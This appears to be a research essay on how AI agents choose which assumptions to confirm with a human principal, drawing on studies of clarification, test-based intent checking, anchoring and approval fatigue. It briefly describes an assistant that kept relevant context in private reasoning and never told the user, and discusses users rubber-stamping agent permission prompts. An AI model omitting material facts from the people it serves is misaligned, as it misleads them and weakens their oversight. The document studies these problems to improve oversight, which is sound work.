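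An agent may be unsure because a task is hard, even when the request is clear, or because it doesn't know what the user wants. Only the second calls for a question to the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate these doubts separately and ask whenever the request seemed incomplete enough. In half of the tasks, he left out details such as the colour of a product or where a household robot should put a mug. On the household tasks, separate ratings improved F1, a combined score for asking when necessary and only when necessary, by 73% over a single confidence rating.

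The results still varied widely between models and tasks. GPT-5.1 asked questions in 48% of the incomplete household tasks, and 94% of the tasks where it asked were incomplete. In shopping, it asked in only 11% of the incomplete tasks, and most of its questions were about complete ones. GLM-4.7 did much better on shopping, asking in 83% of the incomplete tasks, and 69% of the tasks where it asked were incomplete. An agent that notices a missing destination may not notice a missing colour, perhaps because it can buy a shirt of any colour without getting stuck.

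*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. It tested five models in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools. Over 20,160 runs, it compared complete requests with versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Unclear goals reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73 points.

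Huang and colleagues then estimated that if every request for clarification received a complete answer, much of the unfinished work would get done, but most of the broken constraints would remain, because the agents usually hadn't asked about them. This is a good reason to search for assumptions systematically instead of waiting for the agent to run into a problem, which in the order for 130,000 boxes doesn't happen until 1 December.

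### A rule for choosing

Suppose the agent now has forty candidates. As an illustration, it could show an item to the manager only if

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the guess is wrong, d is the detection rate, L is the loss if the agent acts on the error, and c is the cost of the manager's attention. Take the assumption that the warehouse has room for all the boxes. If there is a 10% chance that this is wrong, the manager would catch the error 60% of the time, and the company would otherwise spend $2,000 on outside storage, then showing the item is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $120. Reading and answering it takes her a few minutes, worth $5, so the agent should show it.

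By contrast, the agent might guess that she prefers morning deliveries. Even if this guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost her only $20, so including it for confirmation is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × $20 = $3.60. The agent should leave it out and book a morning delivery.

The idea of weighing the value of an answer against the effort of getting it goes back at least to Ronald Howard's information-value theory of 1966. Zhao and colleagues contrast that theory with their own standard, which requires the agent to check or ask whenever a claim behind its action is unsettled, however unlikely an error is. Their standard suits a request that rests on one or two claims, such as which reservation to cancel. But when an agent plans a season's purchasing for a manager, nearly everything about the future is unsettled, so the manager would have too many assumptions to confirm.

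The detection rate also depends on what the manager knows. She can probably correct a wrong claim about her own racks, but not one about the supplier's bank balance, so d may be close to zero for the balance and the agent would do better to read the supplier's accounts. The rule slightly undervalues such items, because a reply of "I had not considered this" is neither a correction nor a rejection but can still lead the agent to a safer order. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to choose questions about incomplete software tasks based on whether they were relevant and whether the user could answer them. The model matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

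The wording of an assumption matters for the same reason. In the retail experiment, the newest models sometimes reported uncertainty about the account to the user and then changed the wrong one. Ten of these 14 errors followed an answer that couldn't have distinguished the two customers, and none followed an answer that could. If the agent writes "we will use the standard box", the manager may confirm it while thinking of the new one. If it writes "we will use the present box until January" instead, she can tell which box it means and object if that's wrong.

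### What a longer list costs

Applying the rule to each item separately puts too many items on the list. If a longer list leads the manager to skim, every extra item lowers d for all the others.

Suppose she receives five items like the one about storage, each with a 10% chance of being wrong and a $2,000 loss if it is. At a detection rate of 0.6, the list saves $600 on average and costs $25 of her time, for a net gain of $575. The agent has another 15 items, each also with a 10% chance of being wrong but a loss of only $200. At the same detection rate, each would save $12 on average, more than the $5 it costs, so the agent adds them all. With 20 items to read, her detection rate falls to 0.3. The five large items then save $300 and the 15 small ones $90. Subtracting $100 for her time leaves a net gain of $290, about half that of the short list.

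The small items pass the test even at the lower detection rate, since each still saves $6. The agent therefore also has to count how much an added item reduces the savings from the rest of the list. If the sixth item lowers d from 0.60 to 0.58, the first five together save $20 less. The new item saves $11.60 and costs $5, and this $6.60 gain is smaller than the $20 loss, so the agent should leave it out. These detection rates are invented, but a later section reports experiments that measured how often people catch such errors.

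Some evidence from software supports short lists. In *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write smart contracts, programs that move money on a blockchain and that nobody can change afterwards. They had a model briefly describe existing contracts, then measured how closely a contract written from each description behaved like the original. A simulated client with access to the original answered up to ten questions from a checklist. The three most useful questions produced about 62% of the improvement from all ten, and the best five about 74%. The first three on the checklist produced only 37%, so the choice of questions mattered as well as the number. Questions about permissions, when an action should fail, and anything unusual helped most.

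They also found a way to rank questions without knowing the correct contract. They had a model write the program once with the client's answer and once without it, then measured how often the two versions behaved differently. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the questions' real value. The warehouse agent could similarly draft its orders under each answer it thinks plausible and compare them, but this would be less reliable because Goel and colleagues used the client's actual answers. Their ordering did no better than the fixed checklist on descriptions free of false statements, so an agent should learn what to ask from requests like the ones it will receive.

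### Assumptions whose failure would overturn the plan

An earlier method ranks gaps by assigning each one a level of importance. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) did this for vague requests such as finding the best yoga class in "my city". The city received the highest of three levels because the agent can't search without it, and the meaning of "best" received the middle one. This works well for details the agent needs before it can start, but the box size wouldn't have scored highly because the agent could start without it.

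A better test for such cases, from RAND's assumption-based planning, is whether the plan would change if the assumption were false. In his 2002 book, Dewar calls the assumptions that most need attention "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". To test vulnerability, Dewar and colleagues look for a plausible event within the plan's period that would break the assumption and be a change from today. They stress that they are not predicting the event.

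The assumption that the packaging will stay unchanged meets both conditions. If it is false, the agent shouldn't buy 130,000 boxes in October, and companies do change their packaging. The assumption about storage is just as important to the plan, but once someone has measured the racks, it is unlikely to become false before January. The guess about morning deliveries could easily be wrong, but that wouldn't change the order.

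Dewar and colleagues recommend that planners prepare for an assumption's failure by imagining a world in which it has already failed and planning again from there. This is slow work for a committee, but an agent can redraft the October order in seconds for a world with a smaller box. The new plan buys perhaps 65,000 of the present boxes and leaves the rest until December. Comparing the two plans also gives the agent a value for L, since the original would leave $18,200 worth of useless boxes on the shelves.

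The method also covers assumptions that the manager can't settle. For the demand forecast, the agent could define a signpost, an event that shows the assumption weakening, such as orders running 20% above last year's by 10 November. It could take a shaping action, meant to protect the assumption, such as asking sales staff to give warning before they announce a large discount. Or it could take a hedging action, which prepares for the assumption to fail, such as reserving extra boxes that it can cancel. The agent might list these beside the assumption so that the manager can decide whether they are enough.

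An agent can use assumption-based planning even when nobody can estimate q, but the method gives it little help in choosing between two assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. A sensible agent would probably use RAND's test to shorten its list of forty candidates and the formula to rank those that remain. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Their evidence in 1993 was that Army planners had found assumption-based planning useful.

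### What neither side has noticed

All of these methods depend on somebody thinking of the packaging. If the agent had never considered that boxes change size, it would not have given the manager an assumption about box size to reject.

An open question at the end of the list can bring out some of what the principal knows but the list missed. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, the description of a contract omitted who could use its functions. The agent followed convention and restricted some of them to the owner, and the contract it wrote matched the original on only 25% of test transactions. Asked whether anything was unusual, the simulated client explained that anyone could use every function, and the match rose to 100%. Asking the manager "Is anything about packing different this year?" might have worked equally well. But if the marketing department hadn't yet told her about the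 new box, neither the list nor the question would have revealed it.

The agent may also notice something relevant but not mention it. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a retail assistant that recorded the relevant context in its private reasoning but never told the user that it could cancel only her whole order. She confirmed the cancellation. The discussion of slant covers whether training could encourage omissions that suit the agent's plan.

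The agent needs a fair idea of how likely it is to be wrong, even about the assumptions it has noticed. Matsnev compared GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions with how often it completed the task. Its confidence was too high in every test, with an average error of 24 to 66 percentage points. Li, Liu and colleagues found that their system's gap score was negatively correlated with what it was supposed to predict (r = −0.33), and concluded that it could trigger a lookup but not estimate the lookup's value. Goel and colleagues' agents were also poor judges of when they knew enough. One that decided when to stop asked 4.7 questions on average, and its contracts were 5.4 points less faithful than those written after all ten questions.

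None of these tests measured an agent's confidence in its guesses about what a principal takes for granted, which could be more or less accurate than the confidence they did measure. Moderate errors would matter little for the storage item, because it is worth showing whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.4%. But if the real chance is 10% and the agent estimates 0.1%, it will value showing the item at $1.20, less than the $5 cost of asking, and won't show it to the manager.

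## Is confirming a draft less work than writing one's own assumptions?

The selection rule in the previous section assigned a cost of $5 to each item the manager answers. Whether $5 is reasonable depends on how much work she would have done without the agent. To write an assumption herself, she has to think of it and put it into words. If the agent drafts it, she only has to judge it and, if it's wrong, fix it.

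### Recalling, judging and repairing

Let w be the time she needs to recall and word an assumption, j the time to judge one the agent has worded, r the time to repair a bad one, and e the share of drafted items that are wrong. For a list of a given length, confirming a draft is quicker than writing if

j + e × r < w

Suppose a principal takes 10 minutes to recall and word an assumption of her own, 3 minutes to judge one the agent has drafted, and 15 minutes to repair a wrong one. Repairing takes longest because she has to work out what is true and check that the agent has changed the right part of its plan. If one drafted assumption in ten is wrong, each takes her 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.5 minutes on average. Five of them take about 23 minutes, compared with 50 for five of her own.

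Judging a drafted assumption is usually quicker than writing one because people recognise more than they can recall. For example, when Mittal and colleagues surveyed agent users, the users recognised kinds of failure that none of them had mentioned unprompted.

With these invented figures, the saving disappears once the agent gets 47% of the items wrong. Long items also reduce it. "Demand will rise by at most 30%, mostly in December, unless sales runs a discount" contains three claims, and if she needs 8 minutes to judge them, the average time per item rises to 9.5 minutes. A long list can cancel the saving too. Confirming twelve short items takes 54 minutes, which is more work than writing her own five, though the seven extra assumptions may be worth having.

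A draft also doesn't remove the work of finding things out. If she doesn't know whether the racks can hold 130,000 boxes, someone has to measure them, whether she or the agent wrote the assumption. She can confirm it in seconds without measuring, but that saves time only by skipping the check.

### Judging tests instead of writing them

The closest worked example is TiCoder, a Microsoft Research programming tool that presents tests for a developer to judge (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*). Each test pairs an input with an expected output, so it is a small guess about what the developer wants. For instance, if a developer requests a function that recognises lowercase letters joined with an underscore, TiCoder presents a test in which the function accepts "aa_bb_cc". If she rejects the test, her answer shows that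 she meant exactly two groups of letters, which her request left open.

The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads the developer's description and writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests.
2. TiCoder runs the tests on the programs, ranks the tests, and shows the developer the top one.
3. The developer answers yes, no or undefined. "Undefined" is for tests that make no sense, such as one that expects a square root for −4.
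4. After a yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined", it keeps them all.
5. TiCoder ranks the remaining programs and asks about another test, until it reaches a limit on questions or runs out of tests. It then gives the developer the surviving programs and the tests she approved.

The ranking in step 2 keeps the number of questions low. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) scores a test by counting how many programs pass and how many fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. If 50 of 100 programs pass, the score is 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. If all 100 pass, the score is 0, because a yes would eliminate nothing and a no would eliminate everything. This resembles the comparison of plans in the previous section, where the agent drops a question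 if every answer leads to the same purchase.

In the 2022 tests, Codex, then OpenAI's model for code, wrote the programs. One answer raised the share of tasks solved on the MBPP benchmark by 22 percentage points, and five answers raised it by 38. On HumanEval, another benchmark, the gains were 25 and 54 points. Fakhoury and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models. The table shows the share of MBPP tasks for which TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct after up to five yes-or-no answers.

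| Model | No questions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 15% | 29% | 38% | 45% | 50% | 54% |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 48% | 68% | 76% | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| GPT-4-32k | 67% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

GPT-4 gained 14 points from the first question and only 2 from the next four, whereas the much weaker CodeGen-6B kept improving with every answer. All of these models are now old, and a current one would probably need to ask little about tasks this simple. The paper's abstract also overstates the average gain after five questions, reporting 46 points when the results table gives about 34, even for the version of TiCoder with the largest gains.

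The researchers used each benchmark's reference solution, rather than a person, to answer all of these questions, so every answer was correct. They describe the results as an upper bound.

When GPT-4 received the benchmark's own tests along with the request, as if the user had written them all, it solved 81% of the MBPP tasks. TiCoder solved 82% after one yes-or-no answer from the user. On HumanEval, TiCoder solved 76% and GPT-4 with the tests solved 70%. Much of TiCoder's advantage comes from running the programs on a test and discarding those that don't match it, whereas GPT-4 only read the tests and sometimes wrote a program that failed them. A user who wrote one good test and had software discard the programs that failed it might do just as well, but she would first have to think of the test.

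### What fifteen people did with the tests

Fakhoury and colleagues then ran a study with 15 people. Each participant completed three programming tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five. The first assistant only displayed the five programs. The second showed two tests, asked whether each should pass, and removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The third showed the same test inputs but asked the participant for the expected outputs.

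| | All five programs | Judge the test | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

Participants who judged tests were right about twice as often as those who had only the programs. Those who supplied outputs were also more accurate, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Both kinds of test lowered participants' reported mental load, while the differences in time were not statistically significant.

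Mental load was almost the same in the last two columns. In both, the assistant had already chosen which input to ask about, so the only extra work for participants with the third assistant was producing the answer. This suggests that most of the saving comes from not having to think of the input. If the same holds for assumptions, the manager might find answering "What do you expect demand to do?" about as easy as judging "Demand will rise by at most 30%", because the agent brings up demand either way. This is tentative, because the study had only 15 participants and their answers were very short.

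Participants made more mistakes when they had to produce the answer themselves. One test asked for the smallest missing number in the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly accepted it. When the assistant hid that answer, half of the participants wrote 3. The researchers point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

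In TiCoder, a mistaken answer eliminates every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about. The manager needs the same option, because a hasty yes about storage could lead the agent to stop looking for a warehouse.

The study's design also favored TiCoder in one respect. The researchers chose tests that would eliminate at least one wrong program, so nobody spent time on a useless question.

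### Longer statements are harder to judge

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, places TiCoder within a broader programme of research on intent formalization, which he defines as automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that software can check. The simplest specifications are tests, followed by assertions that a program checks as it runs, logical statements that a verifier can prove for every possible input, and specialised languages from which software can generate correct code. Lahiri writes that the research so far has mostly used benchmark problems. TiCoder dates from a time when coding tools completed a few lines and the developer read them. Agents now write entire features that nobody may read, so he considers checking the specification more important than before.

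The main difficulty he identifies is that only the user can say whether a specification is right. He proposes two measures that reduce the user's work. A specification is sound if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Software can estimate both from a set of tests. It checks that the specification accepts each correct output, then alters the outputs and counts how many of the wrong ones the specification rejects.

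One of his examples shows how hard it can be to judge a specification. GPT-4 wrote one for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because nothing in it requires the result to include the shared elements. The automated measures found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labellers had missed.

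Candidate assumptions can also be sound but too weak to be useful. "Demand will rise by at most 300%" is almost certainly true, but it rules out so little that the agent can't use it to decide how much to order. The manager would confirm it in a second and gain nothing. To see the problem, she has to work out what it leaves open, which takes much longer than checking whether it is true. A concrete version such as "130,000 boxes will last until January" is easier to judge, much as a test is easier to judge than a logical formula.

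Lahiri also reports the study of 15 people, whom he calls professional developers. The study's table lists nine of them as academics, whom the paper describes as PhD students. This matters a little when comparing effort, since people who program for a living may need less help to find a bug.

### Questions from a model or a prompt from the user

The researchers gave TiCoder's participants their tasks, so the participants didn't have to describe what they wanted. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's questions work better than a user's own description. Each of the 388 participants had up to five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like.

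Some participants wrote a paragraph in their own words. Others answered GPT-4, which either invented examples for them to classify, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. For the articles, two further groups classified real examples, which the software picked at random or for variety. Every participant then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what the person had written. The researchers measured the probability it gave to the person's actual answer.

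The questioning methods did better than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish this for the subject of stolen bread. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and found classifying examples and answering yes-or-no questions the easiest.

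The paragraph writers also thought they had covered more than they had. On a scale from 1 to 7, those describing their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the stolen bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4's predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information at all. The time a person spends writing her own list therefore underestimates the work of writing a complete one, because she may stop early, thinking she has finished.

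Unlike these questions, a drafted assumption already contains an answer. "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" doesn't imply that the person does. Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people who had answered questions with those of people who had written paragraphs, and found no sign that the questions had shifted anyone's preferences. Drafted statements might well have shifted them. The yes-or-no results are good evidence that answering is easy, but they don't show whether people's answers would change if the agent proposed them.

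### Editing an agent's plan

In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a document editor for researchers, the agent comes closer to drafting a position of its own. It proposes a plan for a research task, such as finding and comparing papers. The user can edit, add or delete steps, and assign each one to herself or to the agent. She can also return to the plan after seeing the results of the first few steps.

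Sixteen researchers used Cocoa on unfinished questions from their own projects and completed 86 steps. They edited 28 steps (33%), reassigned 15 (17%), added 12 (14%) and deleted 4 (5%). The paper's table gives the edited share as 36.5%, but 28 out of 86 is 32.6%, the figure in its text. The 86 completed steps presumably include the 12 added steps and exclude the 4 deleted ones. If so, the agent drafted 78 steps, and participants edited up to 36% of them.

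People left about two-thirds of the steps as the agent had written them, and when they changed the plan, they edited steps much more often than they deleted them. This is encouraging, because adjusting a step is less work than replacing it.

The Cocoa study didn't find that the drafted plan reduced effort overall. Participants used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat assistant, and rated them about equally easy to use. They found Cocoa easier to steer, and spent 34% of the session reading its output, compared with 54% for the chat assistant. Some of the time saved on reading went into changing the plan and correcting intermediate results. Nobody in the study wrote a plan from scratch, so it can't show whether editing the agent's plan was quicker than writing one.

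Feng and colleagues also found that people treated a draft differently when they had more time. In the 90-minute lab sessions, most participants handed every step to the agent, even those it had assigned to them. One said he didn't have enough time to work on his own steps. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, often those involving strategy or writing.

### What an acceptance rate can't show

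It would be convenient to judge a draft by how much of it people accept. Suppose the manager accepts every correct item and catches wrong ones at the detection rate, d. She then accepts the correct share of the list, 1 − e, together with the errors she misses, e × (1 − d). The total is

acceptance rate = 1 − e × d

If a principal accepts 97% of the drafted assumptions, she may have caught every error in a list where 3% were wrong, or only one in ten errors in a list where 30% were wrong. The acceptance rate would rise to 100% if she stopped reading and approved everything. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know which assumptions were wrong, for example by planting a few errors in the list.

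Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for a single action, such as running a command. Anthropic suspected that many users were approving without reading, so it paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

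Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the effect of repetition, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

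That remedy wouldn't work as well for assumptions. Software can often recognise a dangerous command from the command itself, but it can't tell whether the manager expects demand to rise by 30%.

Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, which is plausible, since a plan appears once, before the work starts. But the rates could also differ because a plan has more steps to object to. If a plan has 16 steps, and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each and rejects the plan if she objects to any, she will reject 39% of such plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if she reads them no more carefully than single actions.

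### How people respond to repeated requests

People who face many requests for approval tend to find ways to avoid them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports the study's finding that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share had passed 40% by 750 sessions. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

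Experienced users may still be supervising, but approving less in advance and watching for trouble instead. In the same study, Anthropic found that interruptions rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. The company also notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the drop in advance approval may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

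Watching an agent and interrupting it is a reasonable way to supervise its work on code that the user can restore. It would help the warehouse manager much less, because the agent buys all the boxes in one step.

A list of assumptions also arrives less often than a permission prompt. If she delegates one season's purchasing, she reads one list and doesn't get into the habit of skimming. But if she delegates twenty small purchases a day, with five assumptions each, she has 100 items to check, most of them correct and many of them familiar. At 3 minutes each they would take five hours, so she would have to skim. The lists would then take little of her time, but only because she was no longer checking them.

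### When the saving is real

A draft saves the manager the most work when an item is hard to think of but easy to judge, like the packaging assumption. It saves her less on the demand forecast, because she would have thought of demand anyway and has to work out what she expects before she can judge the agent's 30%. If she confirms the figure without doing so, she saves time but the agent learns very little.

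The saving also depends on the agent's accuracy, which may be lowest when she most needs help. After three seasons with her, an agent can draft short items that are nearly always right. In the first season, more of its guesses will be wrong and she will spend longer correcting them, but this is also when she has the most assumptions it doesn't know about.

None of these studies measured the effort of confirming assumptions in particular. To measure it, researchers could ask one group of managers to write their assumptions, a second to judge an agent's draft, and a third to answer open questions on subjects the agent had chosen. They would need to record time and mental load, and to put some deliberate errors in the draft to check whether managers who finished quickly had read it all.

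## Do people accept wrong assumptions because the agent wrote them down?

Anchoring, acquiescence, a pre-filled answer or a gap in the agent's list could each change what the warehouse manager tells the agent, even if she reads the list carefully. For example, she might accept a draft that allows for a 30% rise in demand when she would have forecast 10% in response to an open question.

### How a draft can change her answers

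In the anchoring case, the manager thinks the agent's 30% is too high and lowers it to 20%. Without the draft, she would have said 10%, and the agent would have ordered 110,000 boxes. It orders 120,000 instead, and the extra 10,000 cost $2,800. Because she corrected the item, it counts as a detected error, even though half of the gap between the agent's figure and her own remains.

Acquiescence can lead people to agree with statements that contradict each other. If the manager has no firm view on packaging, she may agree that the box will stay the same all season. If the agent had instead written that the company will probably change the box before January, she might just as easily have agreed with that. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, attribute acquiescence in surveys to an impulse to agree, a wish to be liked, or a wish to avoid arguing with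 the interviewer. The last two motives may be weaker when software asks the question.

People also tend to leave pre-filled entries unchanged, which is called the default effect. If the agent has already ticked "confirm" beside the storage item, the manager may submit the form without measuring the racks, whereas she would have left an empty box blank until someone had measured them. This can happen without her agreeing with the item or even reading it.

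Finally, she may overlook assumptions the list leaves out. If the agent doesn't mention packaging, she may check the other four items, find them reasonable and grant authority without wondering what else she is assuming. The detection rate doesn't measure this kind of error because it covers only the candidate assumptions she sees.

### Annotators who saw a model's labels

Researchers can measure a draft's influence by having people label text with and without a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to label interviews about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. The experts could assign several topics to the same paragraph. Each expert labelled one interview without help and another with GPT-4's labels attached to each paragraph.

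The experts' agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they could see its labels, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Agreement rose for all four experts, but one's went from 29% to 84% and another's only from 60% to 62%. Some of this variation may come from the interviews, since nobody labelled the same one twice. The suggestions also raised the experts' average speed from 96 to 225 words a minute, excluding one expert whom interruptions had slowed down.

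Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran a much larger experiment, with 410 online annotators and more than 7,000 annotations (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025). In the main part, groups of five annotators labelled 200 quotations from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text, as the same line with AI named as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose.

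| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highest figure in the bottom row, 38%, comes from the pre-highlighted form, which fits a default effect. But most of the increase occurred without pre-highlighting, since printing the suggestions as text was enough to raise full consensus from 8% to at least 28%. Telling annotators that the labels came from AI made little difference. The manager may therefore accept a candidate assumption mainly because it is in front of her and looks plausible, whoever wrote it.

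These annotators took longer with suggestions, whereas Choi and colleagues' experts got faster. They averaged 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions, 78 with text suggestions and 66 with the pre-highlighted form. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for the extra time. Both the text and pre-highlighted groups gave these ratings, so the 12-second difference between them suggests that highlighting saved some effort compared with reading a suggestion and then entering it.

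Without suggestions, annotators found only 4 quotations in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, but they found 19 when GPT-4's suggestions were shown as text. An analyst using the second set of annotations would have treated this motive as one of the more common ones instead of a rare one.

Neither experiment had an answer key for these labels. GPT-4 may have misled the annotators, or it may have pointed out things they had overlooked. Researchers need a setting with known correct answers to tell which happened.

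### Pre-filled statements about oneself

Long-running surveys often remind people of their previous answers, a practice called dependent interviewing. For example, an interviewer might tell a woman that she was working as a pharmacist last time and ask whether she still is. Without such reminders, people often describe an unchanged situation differently from one interview to the next, so the survey appears to show a change that didn't happen. Reminders reduce these errors, but people may confirm an old answer that is no longer true.

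Because of a data-processing error, a German panel survey's files listed 393 households as receiving a welfare benefit at their last interview, when they had reported that the benefit had ended. Interviewers read this false answer back to the head of each household and asked how long the payments had continued. Eggs and Jäckle matched 354 of these households to official benefit records and found that a large proportion of respondents had accepted the false statement.

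The wording made the error easy to accept. Interviewers didn't ask whether the statement was correct, so anyone who noticed the error had to interrupt to dispute it. An agent would create the same problem by asking, "How many more of the present boxes should we buy in December?" The question assumes the company should buy more of them, so a manager who disagreed would have to object to the question itself.

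Respondents with more complicated benefit histories were more likely to accept the false answer, which suggests that many of them had trouble remembering. Signs of satisficing (settling for the first plausible answer to save effort) didn't predict who would accept it. If the same is true of the manager, she may miss the packaging error because her memory of the August meeting is vague, even if she takes the list seriously.

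Eggs and Jäckle also describe an American survey that Aughinbaugh and Gardecki analysed in 2008. Interviewers mistakenly reminded 610 people of a benefit status that contradicted their most recent answer, and only a third corrected it. Some of these people had probably answered wrongly the last time, so the reminder was right and they had nothing to correct. Among people whose reminder was wrong, the share who corrected it was therefore probably somewhat above a third.

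Tax experiments allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers know the correct figures and can give some participants a blank form. In *Less cheating?* (Fochmann, Mueller and Overesch, 2021), participants completed a mock income tax return. Those whose form already showed the correct income declared it more honestly than those with a blank form. Compliance was also higher when the pre-filled amount was too high, but it was no higher than with a blank form when the amount was too low, which would save participants tax.

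*How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* describes a similar experiment with less favourable results. Correctly pre-filled forms again produced the most accurate returns, followed by blank forms, forms that overstated what people owed, and forms that understated it. Some participants also had to confirm each amount separately, which is close to what the warehouse agent asks of the manager. This improved compliance only when the form overstated what they owed.

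People may leave errors in a tax return deliberately, so these results partly measure honesty. But they also suggest that separate confirmation works best when the person has a reason to object. The manager may be slower to question "the warehouse has room" than "prices will rise by 15%", because accepting the first spares her from arranging outside storage today. If the racks are too small, she will still have to pay for that storage in November.

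### Editing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can recognise and repair an agent's flawed plan. Its 248 participants worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. The agent drafted a plan for each task, and three of the six plans had flaws. Before the agent carried out the plans, 121 participants could edit them, while the other 127 had to take them as written. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome.

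The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5. The table compares the original plans with the edited ones and shows how many of the 127 participants who couldn't edit distrusted each plan. The ranges cover two groups in each column, because half of the participants also supervised the agent as it worked.

| Task | Score of the agent's plan | Average score after editing | Distrusted the original |
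|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–20% |
| Pay a credit-card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 3–6% |
| Book return flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 13–16% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 19% |

On average, about 13% of participants distrusted a flawed plan, about the same share as distrusted a correct one, so those who objected were no better than chance at identifying the flawed plans. All six plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required, which He and colleagues suggest made the flawed ones look trustworthy.

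In the currency task, the user wanted to make two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained, so it would skip one of them. When participants couldn't edit the plan, the task failed every time, yet at least 80% of them trusted the plan. When they could edit it, 10% to 13% of attempts succeeded.

The trust figures are less worrying for the credit-card plan. Although the researchers classed it as flawed, it produced the correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so participants who trusted it to work were often right. The plan for Japan received full marks, but the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out, and only 6% of automatic runs succeeded. Approving a sound plan, or a sound list of assumptions, therefore doesn't guarantee a good result.

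Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Only the currency plan improved, while the credit-card plan didn't change significantly and the other four got worse. Some of this decline was unavoidable, because a plan that starts with a score of 5 can only stay the same or lose points. But the repair plan started at 3 and also got worse, so people sometimes damaged plans that had room to improve. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 89–95% without editing to 75–82% with it.

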